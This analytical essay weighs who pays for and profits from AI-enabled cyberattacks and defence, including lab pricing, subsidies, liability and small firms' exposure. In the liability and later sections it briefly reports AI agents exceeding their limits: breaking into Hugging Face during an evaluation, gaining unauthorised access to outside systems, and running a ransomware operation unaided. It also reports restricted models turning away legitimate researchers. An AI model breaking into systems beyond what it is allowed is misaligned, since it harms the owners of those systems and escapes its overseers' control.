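Cloudflare's fullest reply is Prince and Starzak's *Cloudflare's abuse policies & approach* (2022). They argue that nobody should use cyberattacks to decide what stays online, and compare withdrawing protection to a fire department refusing to put out fires in the homes of bad people. Cloudflare had twice dropped sites it found reprehensible, the neo-Nazi Daily Stormer in 2017 and the forum 8chan in 2019. After each decision, authoritarian governments increasingly asked it to drop human rights groups, sometimes quoting its own reasons. Prince and Starzak conclude that Cloudflare should act like a utility and follow the law instead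 of its own opinions. They add that most of its customers pay nothing.

Cloudflare had also said that law enforcement in some cases required it not to cut off a website (Paine, 2016, *Re: cloudflare hosting a ddos service?*). Krebs mentions a Cloudflare-protected forum for stolen credit cards that turned out to be an FBI trap.

The reply is stronger for offensive speech than for booters. A company can refuse to judge opinions and still refuse to protect a shop that sells attacks, just as Cloudflare already forbids malware in the content it hosts itself. The precedent Cloudflare fears is also less dangerous here, because a government would struggle to describe a human rights group as a booter. But someone would still have to tell booters from legitimate services that test how much traffic a website can handle, which is what many booters claim to be.

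The dispute continues. Spamhaus' *Too big to care?* (2024) urged Cloudflare to review its abuse policies. On 30 April 2026, the day after Theori announced Copy Fail, an attack took down the websites of Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, for about 20 hours. It also disrupted the service that gives other software information about Ubuntu's security flaws. The group that claimed responsibility said it had rented an attack tool called Beamed. flyingpenguin's *Can Someone Please Explain Whether Cloudflare Blackmailed Canonical?* (2026) used the case to renew the charge against Cloudflare. Cloudflare has a real conflict of interest, but "blackmailed" goes too far, because a company can benefit from attacks on its potential customers without threatening anyone.

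### The races compared

| Race | What forced automation | Who paid | Who profited | How it settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Billions of messages a day | Mail hosts, and users through lost time | Large mail hosts and makers of filters | Filters hide most spam, at a continuing cost |
| Proof of work for email | The same spam | All senders would have paid in computing time | Spammers with stolen machines would have had an advantage | It never became a general requirement |
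| Antivirus | Malware that copied and changed itself | Subscribers, then also makers of operating systems | Antivirus companies | Basic protection became free, and businesses pay for more |
| CAPTCHAs | Software that opened accounts in bulk | Websites and their users | Solving services | Attackers can pay a small price to get past |
| Denial of service | More traffic than one website could absorb | Large networks and their paying customers | The same networks, and sellers of attacks | Large networks absorb most attacks, which continue |

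Attackers are still active in all these areas, but individual defenders mostly stopped spending more whenever attackers escalated. A mail host, an operating system maker or a large network took over the work and spread the cost over many users. Proof of work would have put the burden on each sender, and it was the only one of these defences that never came into general use.

### Where the comparison fails

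Earlier security tools mostly helped defenders. A spam filter is little use for sending spam, and a virus signature can't be used to break into a computer. But a general AI model can find software flaws for either side, so a lab that improves its model for defenders usually improves it for attackers too.

General models also weaken a protection that websites had in the CAPTCHA race. Software solvers failed commercially because someone had to write a new one for each new design. A model that can read images can attempt a puzzle it has never seen, without anyone spending $10,000 on a solver. Motoyama and colleagues had warned that a technical breakthrough could reverse the websites' advantage. General models may also weaken other defences that rely on attackers needing custom-built tools.

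On the other hand, an AI company can refuse customers, whereas no supplier could cut off a spammer who controlled a million infected computers. Cloudflare is the closest precedent, because it could have refused to protect booters but decided not to. An AI company would find it harder to call itself a neutral utility, because its own model would be carrying out the attack, while Cloudflare only protected the websites that sold attacks. Refusing a customer still does little good if an open-weight model can do the same job.

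Spam and junk traffic keep coming no matter how much defenders block, but a software flaw can be patched permanently. The earlier arms races are therefore a better guide to the cost of detecting intruders than to the cost of hardening software.

For companies that sell inference, the biggest difference from earlier arms races may be how quickly its price falls. The price of solving a thousand CAPTCHAs fell from about $10 to $1 in four years. Withers's figures imply that the price of a given level of AI capability has fallen at least tenfold every year. A scan that is too expensive to give away today could be cheap enough in two years for an operating system maker to include, as Microsoft did with antivirus. AI companies could then charge extra mainly for what their newest models can do, so they would have to keep improving them.

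## What inference providers gain and lose

Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, which let outsiders study its finances in detail for the first time. Its revenue in the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, about 13.5 times as much as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) reports net revenue retention of about 900 per cent, which means customers who were already buying a year earlier now spend about nine times as much.

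Neither article gives a figure for security work, and no AI lab appears to have disclosed one. Any estimate of what attacks are worth to a provider has to rely on prices, the budgets of special programmes and a few customers' bills.

### How much attackers pay

Defenders mostly pay the list price or a negotiated discount, but many attackers don't, so a provider may not profit from both sides even if both need models. An attacker who uses a stolen account leaves the account's owner with the bill, and if the owner refuses to pay, the provider gets no money for running the model. Someone who illegally resells access may have paid the provider in full or signed up with a stolen card. An attacker with an open-weight model pays a hosting company, or pays no provider if it runs the model on its own machine. The attackers the NCSC described in November used open-weight models and resold access, so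 probably little of their money reached the frontier labs.

Anthropic estimates in its S-1 filing that customers who broke its usage policies or commercial terms accounted for 5 to 7 per cent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion.

The estimate doesn't measure revenue from hackers, because the filing doesn't identify the customers, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026), and a customer can break commercial terms without attacking anyone. It also leaves out any attackers Anthropic hasn't caught. Anthropic books revenue as it provides the service, so it has already counted a customer's payments by the time it closes the account. Anthropic strengthened its enforcement in August and September and expects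 the share to shrink, though some customers could return with new accounts. It warns that enforcement could slow its growth.

Even a large number of attacks would use little inference by a frontier lab's standards. A typical takeover of AISI's hardest simulated network cost $168. A million such runs would cost $168 million, or about 0.5 per cent of Anthropic's revenue over those nine months.

A provider probably earns much more from the spending that attacks cause among defenders than from the attackers themselves. Suppose attackers spend $1 million on inference, $200,000 of it with one lab. If the attacks lead defenders to spend an extra $10 million on security and a tenth of that goes to the same lab, it earns another $1 million. These numbers are invented, but defenders could plausibly spend many times what attackers do, since spam cost its victims about 100 times what it earned spammers.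 In this example, the lab could ban every attacker and still keep five-sixths of the extra revenue, as long as the attacks continued with someone else's model.

### When the same work gets cheaper

A defender that has an agent test 1,000 systems every month would pay about $2.0 million a year for 12,000 tests at $168 each. The $168 is again the price from AISI's attack test, and a routine check of one system could cost much less. A thousand such customers would bring in $2 billion, or 3 per cent of what Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate.

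The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If the price of these tests fell that fast, then a year later the same work would cost about $155,000. The provider's revenue would hold steady only if the customer ran 13 times as many tests, for example by testing 13,000 systems a month instead of 1,000, or by testing the same 1,000 every two or three days.

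Whether customers would do so depends on the elasticity of demand, ε. If a 13-fold fall in price multiplies usage by 13^ε, it multiplies the annual bill by 13^(ε − 1).

| Elasticity ε | Usage rises | Annual bill |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not at all | $155,000 |
| 0.5 | 3.6-fold | $559,000 |
| 1 | 13-fold | $2.0 million |
| 1.2 | 22-fold | $3.4 million |

Demand for hardening may level off. Once an agent has thoroughly tested a system, its owner has little reason to pay for another test until the system changes or a better model comes out. Demand for detection has more room to grow, because alerts arrive every day and most organisations can't afford to have an agent investigate all of them. At a thirteenth of the price, they could investigate many more.

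Some evidence comes from outside security. Forrester's *OpenAI’s Daybreak Promises To Improve AppSec But Introduces A New Pricing Model* cites a Deloitte guide on AT&T, the American telecoms company, whose usage rose from 8 billion to 27 billion tokens a day within months while its cost per task fell by 90 per cent. Its total bill fell by about two-thirds if tasks got cheaper because each token cost a tenth as much, but more than tripled if they got cheaper because each task used fewer tokens at the same price.

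Anthropic's retention figure is clearer. Its older customers used so much more that they spent nine times as much, despite any price cuts. But coding probably accounts for much of the increase, and few customers could keep raising their spending that fast for long.

Epoch AI's estimate is for the price of a fixed level of ability, and prices for the newest models fall more slowly. Mythos 5.2 is better than Mythos Preview and costs about a third as much per token as Preview did eight months earlier. Some savings don't appear in token prices. Customers who moved from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 paid 40 per cent less for each task, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026).

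A provider can earn less revenue from a customer and still make as much profit if its costs fall too. OpenAI cut the price of Luna, the cheapest GPT-5.6 model, by roughly 80 per cent three weeks after launch. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that OpenAI had made the systems that run its models more efficient. Cheaper Chinese open-weight models had also put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their prices. Luna's input price fell to 20 cents per million tokens, and the input price of its successor, GPT-6 Luna, is 10 cents.

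Anthropic's margins can change quickly. Its adjusted operating margin, which excludes stock-based pay and charitable donations, rose from minus 13 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 to 19 per cent in the second. Mowshowitz puts it at 11 per cent in the third. New model pricing and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). Revenue still grew by 45 per cent, but would have grown by about 50 per cent without those reductions.

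Anthropic has also committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing, by Mowshowitz's count. That is almost 12 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, though the payments will presumably be spread over many years. Anthropic needs usage to keep rising to meet these commitments, so it has reason to seek security customers even when each test earns very little.

### What the labs charge and what they give away

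Anthropic and OpenAI both sell their strongest security models only to customers they have approved. The prices below are in dollars per million tokens.

| Offer | Who can buy it | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Participants in Project Glasswing | 25.00 | 125.00 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Vetted security teams and life scientists | 8.00 | 40.00 |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Approved defenders | 4.00 | 20.00 |
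| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Defenders with a further approval | 12.50 | 75.00 |

According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that block or limit what it does in risky areas. The two cost the same, so Anthropic charges nothing extra for the abilities it withholds from the public, but it requires customers to get approval to use them.

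OpenAI charges more for its specialised model. Daybreak Blue gives approved customers GPT-5.6 Sol at that model's ordinary rate, which was promotional and guaranteed only until 21 November. Daybreak Red costs about three times as much for input and almost four times as much for output. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Cyber* lists a model at the same price as Red and describes it as trained specifically for jobs such as vulnerability research and checking exploits. The higher price could cover the extra training and vetting, or just reflect what a bank's security team is willing to pay.

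The labs have also given a lot of inference away. Anthropic promised participants in *Claude Project Glasswing* up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. OpenAI offered $10 million in credits in February 2026, when it launched its identity-checking scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber. By September it had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces and, in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support. It wants defenders to use the $1 billion within six months.

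The labs are giving up less than these sums. A credit worth $100 at list price costs a lab only what it spends to run the model, and many recipients wouldn't have bought the inference otherwise. Some will become paying customers when their credits run out, much as free antivirus programs attracted buyers for the paid versions.

Whether a provider gives credits or money also matters. Anthropic's credits for Glasswing were 25 times the size of its donations. Credits can pay for an agent to write and test patches, but the open-source maintainers who received Anthropic's reports were already short of time to review them. Without donations to pay for that time, credits may just give maintainers more reports to review.

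Both labs have also started selling finished security products. Claude Security now runs on Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI's Daybreak includes tools that scan code and propose fixes. Nearly all of the revenue from such work should still come from tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* lists a fee of 8 cents an hour for hosting an agent, so running one nonstop for a month would add less than $60 to the token bill.

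The labs don't keep everything their customers pay. Nolan reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue goes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and that all three also compete with it for users. Google can profit from a wave of attacks by selling its own models, offering Anthropic's through its cloud, and investigating break-ins through Mandiant, which it owns. A cloud company that also hosts open-weight models earns something whichever model the defender chooses.

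### Security companies that pay by the token

Most organisations buy security products from companies such as CrowdStrike or Palo Alto Networks rather than buying tokens for security directly. These products increasingly include a lab's model. More than 35 products and services already include OpenAI's Daybreak models. Forrester expects the established security companies to continue managing the workflow and keeping the records while the labs supply the models.

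Security companies usually charge a fixed price per employee or device but pay the labs by the token, a mismatch that Danelle Au describes in SecurityWeek. Suppose a customer pays a security company $60 a year for each of its 10,000 devices, or $600,000 a year. If the company's agent investigates 100 alerts a day at $2 each, the tokens cost $73,000 a year, or 12 per cent of the fee. If noisy attacks raise that to 1,000 alerts a day, the tokens cost $730,000 a year and the company loses money on the customer.

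A security company in that position can cap the number of investigations, switch to a cheaper model, or sell "AI credits" that run out. Au expects many to choose credits, which pass the risk on to the customer. The customer might then run out of credits during an attack. An attacker who knew this could first set off thousands of false alarms to use up the credits, though the alarms might also prompt a person to investigate.

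Au reports that Palo Alto Networks spent more than $1 million on tokens to test Mythos on its own source code, and that the model found more than two dozen critical vulnerabilities. That is around $40,000 per critical vulnerability, compared with £32 per finding in the British government's trial, which counted findings of every severity. A conventional penetration test, in which outside experts attack a company's systems, costs $50,000 to $150,000 by Forrester's figures.

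Forrester doubts that AI will replace the tools companies already use to check their code. Those tools give the same result every time and use no tokens, so it makes sense to run them first and leave the difficult flaws to a model. Forrester expects a large American company to keep spending $200,000 to $1 million or more on these tools in 2027, and to pay OpenAI another $250,000 to $2 million or more for each major body of code. On that forecast, the labs' revenue is in addition to the security companies' revenue, and penetration testers are the most likely to lose business soon.

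The forecast may already be too high. Forrester made it before OpenAI published prices for Daybreak, using GPT-5.5's rates of $5 for input and $30 for output as a guide. Daybreak Blue's autumn rates were a fifth lower for input and a third lower for output.

Investors seem to have agreed that both groups would gain. Surnow reports that the Nasdaq's cybersecurity index and the shares of CrowdStrike, SentinelOne, Palo Alto Networks, Okta and Fortinet all rose in the months after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. Surnow also says that Anthropic's valuation and demand for Claude boomed after Mythos came out. By October, people familiar with Anthropic's plans were discussing a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion.

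It is hard to tell how much of this was due to Mythos, because share prices over several months also reflect other events and movements in the whole market. A better test would compare security companies with other software companies in the days around the announcement.

The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* attributes Anthropic's growth to demand for coding and, more recently, to Mythos. Direct sales of Mythos can't have contributed much at first, because only about 50 organisations had access for the first two months, and about 200 after that. To account for a tenth of Anthropic's $11.6 billion revenue in the second quarter, 200 organisations would have had to spend almost $6 million each in three months, on top of any free credits. Mythos may have helped more as an advertisement, by persuading companies that Anthropic's other models were worth buying.

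### The cost of keeping attackers out

A provider that adds safeguards loses some honest customers. Suppose 1,000 customers want help with security work, of whom ten are attackers and the rest are defenders. A filter that stops 90 per cent of the attackers and 5 per cent of the defenders will turn away nine attackers and about 50 defenders. If each would have spent $10,000 a year, the provider loses $90,000 a year from attackers and about $500,000 from defenders.

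OpenAI admits in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that restrictions have got in the way of legitimate work. Identity checks should mean fewer defenders are wrongly rejected. In tests by Kassianik and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol solved far more puzzles after their account passed the first level of checks. But the checks take staff time, and some small customers won't bother to apply.

Surnow thinks Anthropic's restrictions greatly reduce its customer base, and reports that prominent researchers have complained that the public models are now almost useless for their work. Surnow suggests that AI companies, or someone they trust, scan customers' networks without giving the customers the model. That would let a provider earn money from customers it won't approve for direct access. It would also make the provider responsible for an agent working inside a customer's network, where a mistake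 could take down a service.

Anthropic stores customers' data for 30 days to help it detect misuse. This policy also applies to Mythos, and can prevent a bank or hospital with confidential logs from using it. Mowshowitz says Anthropic's filing discusses the trouble the policy has caused for Fable, and lists it among the reasons for a weak third quarter, along with unpopular models and competition from OpenAI. Anthropic's solution is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which would check for misuse in records stored on the customer's own infrastructure. Until that is ready, some approved security customers can use Mythos 5.2 without Anthropic storing their data.

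Governments can also stop a sale. Earlier in 2026, the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau sent Anthropic a letter restricting foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Surnow, the order was so abrupt that Anthropic had to cut off access broadly. The government later lifted the controls. Until then, a defender that had built its security around Mythos would have had to manage without it, which is a good reason not to depend on a single lab.

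All these restrictions make open-weight models more attractive, and the price of those models limits what a lab can charge for anything they do well enough. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind the best closed ones, a lab has about that long to charge a premium for a new ability before defenders can get something similar elsewhere. Attackers can get it too, so demand for defence will probably continue while the lab's share of it falls.

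### Who is liable when a model breaks in

The victims of a cyberattack usually face the lawsuits. Surnow cites Equifax and Change Healthcare, which customers or government bodies sued over stolen data. Software makers have mostly escaped, including SolarWinds, whose software attackers used in 2020 to reach many of its customers. Anthropic faced no consequences after hackers used Claude for espionage in 2025.

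Surnow thinks AI companies' liability may come to depend on how governments regulate the sale of their models. American gun makers, for instance, are generally immune when someone uses their product to kill, but can lose that immunity if they knowingly break the rules on selling guns. Similar rules for AI could protect a lab from liability only if it checked its customers properly. Surnow thinks that without such rules, it would be harder to hold a lab responsible for what its customers do.

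In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No customer was involved. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. If California wins, labs may be liable for what their own agents do during testing. The ruling might still leave open whether a lab is liable when an attacker pays for an account and lies about the purpose.

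Anthropic could face similar claims. It disclosed in its filing that its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests, according to Nolan. It also warned that "no single insurer" may be able to cover an AI catastrophe, Dina reports. If a lab had a 1 per cent chance each year of losing a $10 billion case, the expected cost would be $100 million a year, as much as all of Glasswing's credits. That average understates the problem, because a lab can't buy enough insurance to replace a rare, very large loss with steady annual premiums.

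### Selling the threat and the remedy

In a draft blog post about Mythos that leaked in the spring of 2026, Anthropic warned of models that could "exploit vulnerabilities in ways that far outpace the efforts of defenders", according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. Anthropic then announced the model together with its credits for defenders. In September, OpenAI likewise predicted far more widespread and sophisticated attacks in the coming months and offered its models as protection.

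Surnow comes close to alleging a conflict of interest, writing that "Anthropic provides the largest threat to cybersecurity, it also provides the primary solution", and that demand for Claude boomed as a result. Forrester argues that OpenAI's Daybreak won't make security cheaper, because it raises the standard for what counts as security and then charges customers by the token to meet it. Neither accuses a lab of making the danger worse on purpose. Surnow's claim that Anthropic is the largest threat is also doubtful for the attacks so far, since those of autumn 2026 used cheap open-weight models and resold access.

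Anthropic replies that it didn't set out to build a hacking tool. It says Mythos Preview is good at security because it is good at understanding and changing software, and that a model with that skill can find flaws and fix them. OpenAI argues that many companies will soon offer models that can hack, some of them open-weight, so it should get its own to defenders first. In a later update on the programme, it also promises stricter safeguards as its models become more capable.

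Anthropic's point is convincing, though limited. A lab could hardly make a model that writes excellent code but can't recognise a mistake in it. OpenAI's point is a good reason to give defenders early access, but it doesn't justify the speed at which the labs build such models. The programmer who worked for booters also said that someone else would sell the attacks anyway. The labs have a better claim to that defence in that they try to turn attackers away. However, their claim is weakened because the best open-weight models are months behind the closed ones, so until they catch up nobody else is offering everyone the same ability.

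Whether the labs profit from the danger of AI-enabled attacks is a separate question from whether they have an incentive to increase it. Unlike a glazier, who earns money from storms but can't cause them, a lab can affect how dangerous these attacks become, so it matters which of its decisions would raise both the danger and its profits.

Releasing more capable models sooner would do both. But the labs earn most of their money from coding and other general work, so losing their security revenue would do little to slow their race to release better models.

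A lab gains much less from letting attackers use its models than from the defensive spending that attacks cause. In the earlier example, attackers paid the lab $200,000 directly, while defenders paid it $1 million because of the attacks. If banned attackers simply moved to an open-weight model, the lab would lose $200,000 a year but avoid lawsuits, export controls and bad publicity. If the ban ended the attacks, the lab would also lose the $1 million, so it would have less reason to impose one. A lab that cared only about money would ban attackers from its own service and make no effort to stop them elsewhere.

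Labs have an incentive to exaggerate, since frightening warnings are easy to issue and may bring in customers. Outside tests limit how much they can exaggerate. AISI's tests confirmed that Mythos Preview could carry out a long attack, but the NCSC's account of the autumn's attacks was less alarming than the labs' announcements.

The labs' most persistent conflict of interest may be over which remedies they recommend. They earn nothing when a customer switches off an old server or introduces passkeys, and the customer may then need fewer tokens. OpenAI's September announcement describes a "Defense Factory" in which agents continuously look for vulnerabilities and prepare fixes. That could be very useful, but it would also use tokens all the time. Defenders should take a lab's advice on how to use its models seriously, but get a second opinion on how much of their security work needs a model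 at all.

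## Which defenders can afford it, and who might pay for the rest

Many organisations employ nobody who could judge how much of their security work needs an AI model. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, a paper from August 2025, is about these "trailing-edge organizations", which run old software, employ few security specialists and install patches late. It cites a British government survey in which only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40 per cent had adopted two-factor login, and 19 per cent had given staff any security training in the past year.

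Until recently, these firms may have been right to spend so little, because skilled attackers were too scarce to reach most of them. Each year without an attack gave managers another reason not to raise the budget. Besides making attacks cheaper, AI could weaken this protection by letting people without technical training attempt them. It could also deprive investigators of clues such as reused malware and an attacker's working hours, which would give criminals less reason to fear arrest. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) cites JadePuffer, from July 2026, as the first documented ransomware operation that a language model carried out entirely by itself. According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the NCSC thinks that by 2028 attackers will probably use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology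 at scale across critical infrastructure.

Late patching can cause enormous damage even when the attacker earns little. In 2017, the WannaCry ransomware spread through Windows computers whose owners hadn't installed a patch Microsoft had released two months earlier. Victims paid about $250,000 in ransoms, but the attack caused more than $4 billion in losses.

### A lack of money and a lack of people

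Equifax, the American credit-reporting company, had an IT department, regular audits and an executive in charge of security, and it still lost the records of about 148 million people in 2017. On 6 March that year, the developers of Apache Struts, a free tool for building web applications, announced a critical flaw. The Department of Homeland Security warned Equifax, and its staff patched the systems they knew about within days. They missed one old web application, which attackers used to get in that May, and Equifax took another two and a half months to notice. Years earlier, auditors had told the company to automate its patching and keep an accurate list of its machines, but it had not done so.

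*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* suggests that an AI tool could have found the forgotten application by analysing logs and network traffic. Ordinary inventory software might have found it too. Equifax could have afforded either, but two executives shared responsibility for the work and their departments communicated badly.

Small firms can have the same problem on much smaller budgets. Suppose a company spends £1,000 on having a model search its website's code, and the model reports 30 possible flaws. If a contractor charging £300 a day needs half a day to check and fix each one, this work costs £4,500. A 13-fold fall in the price of tokens would reduce the total bill from £5,500 to about £4,580, or by 17 per cent. The company might also respond to the lower price by running a longer search, and end up with 60 findings it can't afford to fix.

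Token prices matter more to an organisation that already has analysts and wants agents to investigate thousands of alerts a day. A large hospital group in that position could use a subsidy immediately, whereas a firm with no security staff would first need someone to read the results.

Cheaper models will help more with reviewing code than with monitoring networks. There are only a few common programming languages, so one tool for reviewing code can suit many companies. Every company's network is different, and someone has to fit a monitoring tool to it. Hiring that person after an attack may be difficult, because security specialists are already scarce and a wave of attacks would send many firms looking for them at once. The work is also slow. When Equifax was breached, it had spent two years on a plan to modernise its security and still hadn't met several of the main goals.

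### Do small and foreign firms lose most?

Surnow expects small and foreign firms to suffer most from AI-enabled attacks. Attackers who want big ransoms prefer rich companies, but they can also afford the best security. Smaller companies may be unable to pay for tokens and staff even if the labs let them use the models. Surnow warns that an attack could bankrupt a small company, and that the cost of security could keep new firms out of some industries and give large firms more of the market.

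British government figures make the danger to small firms plausible. A significant attack costs a British organisation about £195,000 on average, according to DCMS's *New Government-backed cyber security protections could save UK businesses thousands* (2026). That is almost two years' profit for a company with an annual profit of £100,000. Surnow's prediction that farming and mining will be relative winners is less certain. It rests on the two sectors holding little personal data and having few incidents in 2025. But attackers may have ignored them because they weren't worth a skilled person's time, and cheap AI agents could make them worth attacking.

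Surnow's forecast depends partly on access to Mythos, which Surnow says remained largely limited to multinational companies after Project Glasswing grew to about 200 organisations. Surnow infers that small firms will probably be barred from the most advanced models. Anthropic's June announcement partly supports this. The roughly 150 new participants came from more than 15 countries and included companies and nonprofits that maintain software for others. But Anthropic chose participants whose code could cause a catastrophe if someone attacked it. It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people, so an ordinary small business had little chance of getting in.

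Access has since widened. Under the scheme described in Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access to the company's strongest models, which in October included Mythos 5.1. On 30 November, Anthropic extended Mythos 5.2 to verified American public-sector teams (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026). Small firms are no longer excluded in principle, but a trailing-edge firm may not employ a security professional who can apply, so it would probably have to hire a consultant who has access.

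Surnow also says that the White House tried to ban Mythos for foreign firms. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the export controls, which lasted from 12 to 30 June, applied to foreign nationals even in the United States. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so American firms lost access too.

American organisations still had an advantage, because the government let some of them use Mythos 5 again from 26 June, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for its partners abroad. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

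Losing the newest model for 18 days would do little harm to a firm that takes months to patch, but it could do much more harm to a foreign hospital or bank that relied on the model to detect intruders, especially if the next order came during an attack. Britain's government wants some domestic technology for this reason. Stan (2026), in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*, quotes a minister as saying, "We cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas."

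### When one supplier defends many customers

A small firm doesn't need Mythos if the companies that make its software have it. Many of the organisations that joined Glasswing in June were such suppliers, so the selective access that Surnow criticises also helped customers who never used the model. If a maker of accounting software with 10,000 customers spends $100,000 on finding flaws, that comes to $10 per customer. The customers don't have to understand the results, but they may still have to install the patch.

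With a cloud service, the supplier usually installs the patch as well. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* notes that flaws in cloud products get fixed much faster than those in software that customers run themselves. A small firm that moves its email and accounts to a well-run service benefits from that service's security team, much as people who moved to large mail hosts got better spam filters. The firm also takes on the supplier's weaknesses, so it should check how often the supplier has been breached and how quickly it patches.

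This protection doesn't cover everything a firm runs or sets up itself. A cloud host won't normally repair a website the customer built or notice that a former employee's account still works.

Suppliers also depend on other suppliers. In 2014, a flaw called Heartbleed let attackers steal secrets from servers that used the encryption software OpenSSL. Operators of ordinary web servers could quickly install a simple fix. But manufacturers had also built OpenSSL into firewalls and industrial control systems, and their customers had to wait weeks for an update, or never got one if the manufacturer had gone out of business.

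The type of software a firm uses may therefore matter more than its size. A ten-person design studio that uses only cloud services could be safer than a regional hospital with thousands of staff and 20 years of custom-built systems.

### What free audits cost maintainers

Companies of every size use open-source libraries, which are ready-made code that programmers build into their software. Some of these libraries run in millions of systems but have only a few volunteers or underfunded developers to maintain them. An attacker with a large budget for running AI models could come to understand parts of a library better than its maintainers do. The attacker could also search for flaws that appear only when several libraries run together, which maintainers rarely test for.

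AI companies' free audits give these projects a service many could hardly have afforded, since a conventional penetration test can cost tens of thousands of dollars. Maintainers still have to read the reports, some of which are false or trivial. For example, a maintainer who has ten hours a week for security, and who needs an hour to check each report and four more to fix each real flaw, would be able to fix at most two flaws a week.

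| Reports the maintainer receives | Flaws fixed per week |
|---|---|
| One in ten is real | 0.7 |
| 94 per cent are real | 2.0 |
| 94 per cent are real, and a supplied patch cuts each repair to one hour | 4.8 |

The 94 per cent comes from outside security firms, which confirmed that share of the Anthropic findings they reviewed. In this example, screening out false reports almost triples the number of repairs, and supplying good patches more than doubles it again. Whoever runs the model can therefore save maintainers a lot of work by paying for both. Anthropic said in June that it was discussing how to expand the review and patching of open-source flaws and was working on reports that maintainers could sort more easily.

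If reports arrive faster than maintainers can fix them, an audit could leave users worse off, because some researchers publish the flaws they find after a deadline, even if they haven't been fixed. Google's Project Zero allows 90 days. A deadline puts useful pressure on a company with paid staff, but a volunteer with 100 valid reports and time to fix two a week would need almost a year.

### Sharing the cost of a library

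Breunig thinks companies should keep using shared libraries and pool their spending on inference to secure them. After security scares involving LiteLLM and Axios, two widely used packages, other programmers had suggested having coding agents write replacements for the functions a company needs. Breunig argues that a company must secure its own replacement on its own budget, while the users of a library can together spend much more. Breunig concedes that attackers will also spend more on a popular library, because a flaw in it is worth more.

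Suppose 1,000 companies use a library, each spends $1,000 on securing it, and breaking into any one of them is worth $5,000 to an attacker. Together they spend $1 million, and a flaw in the library is worth at most $5 million. A company that writes its own replacement spends $1,000 on securing it, and a flaw in it is worth $5,000. In both cases the most a flaw can be worth is five times the security spending, so sharing the library wouldn't help if only relative spending mattered. Sharing would help if, as Sanfilippo argues, models can find only a limited number of flaws in the library, because companies spending $1 million are much more likely to find them all than a company spending $1,000.

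Companies benefit from a safer library whether or not they contribute. If only one in ten contributed, the budget in the example would fall to $100,000, but a flaw would still be worth up to $5 million. Someone would have to organise the payments, perhaps a foundation or a few of the largest users. A company that needs only a small part of a library may be safer replacing the library, because a hundred lines of code usually contain fewer flaws than fifty thousand.

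### Who could pay, and for what

Some remedies pay for models, some provide people who can use the results, and some reduce the number of flaws that reach customers.

| Remedy | Who pays | Does it pay for models? | Does it provide people? | Does it make software safer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidised access | AI labs or taxpayers | Yes | No | Only if users fix what they find |
| Scanning sold as a service | Customers, perhaps with a subsidy | Customers share the cost | For finding flaws, but often not for fixing them | Only if customers fix the flaws |
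| A public programme such as Cyber Shield | Taxpayers | Yes, for the systems it covers | Some | Possibly, once automated repair works |
| Shared threat data | Governments and the firms that contribute | It reduces duplicated investigations | No | No |
| Liability for software makers | Software makers, then customers through higher prices | No | No, but customers have fewer flaws to deal with | Yes, mainly in new products |

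Subsidised access is the quickest option to arrange, and OpenAI has already committed $1 billion to access, training and support. The main objection is that credits are most useful to organisations that already have the staff to use them well. When the credits run out, a defender may also have to pay full price or give up a tool it relies on.

With a scanning service of the kind Surnow proposes, small firms wouldn't have to run a model themselves. Happe and colleagues expect agents to favour attackers in the short term, but think the agents might eventually give many more organisations access to good defence. Even in 2025, some research agents matched junior penetration testers. But a scan only gives the customer a list of problems, and a firm with no technical staff can't do much with it. Small firms would get more from a service that also fixed the problems, though it would cost more. It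 would also need access to thousands of networks, which would make it a tempting target for attackers.

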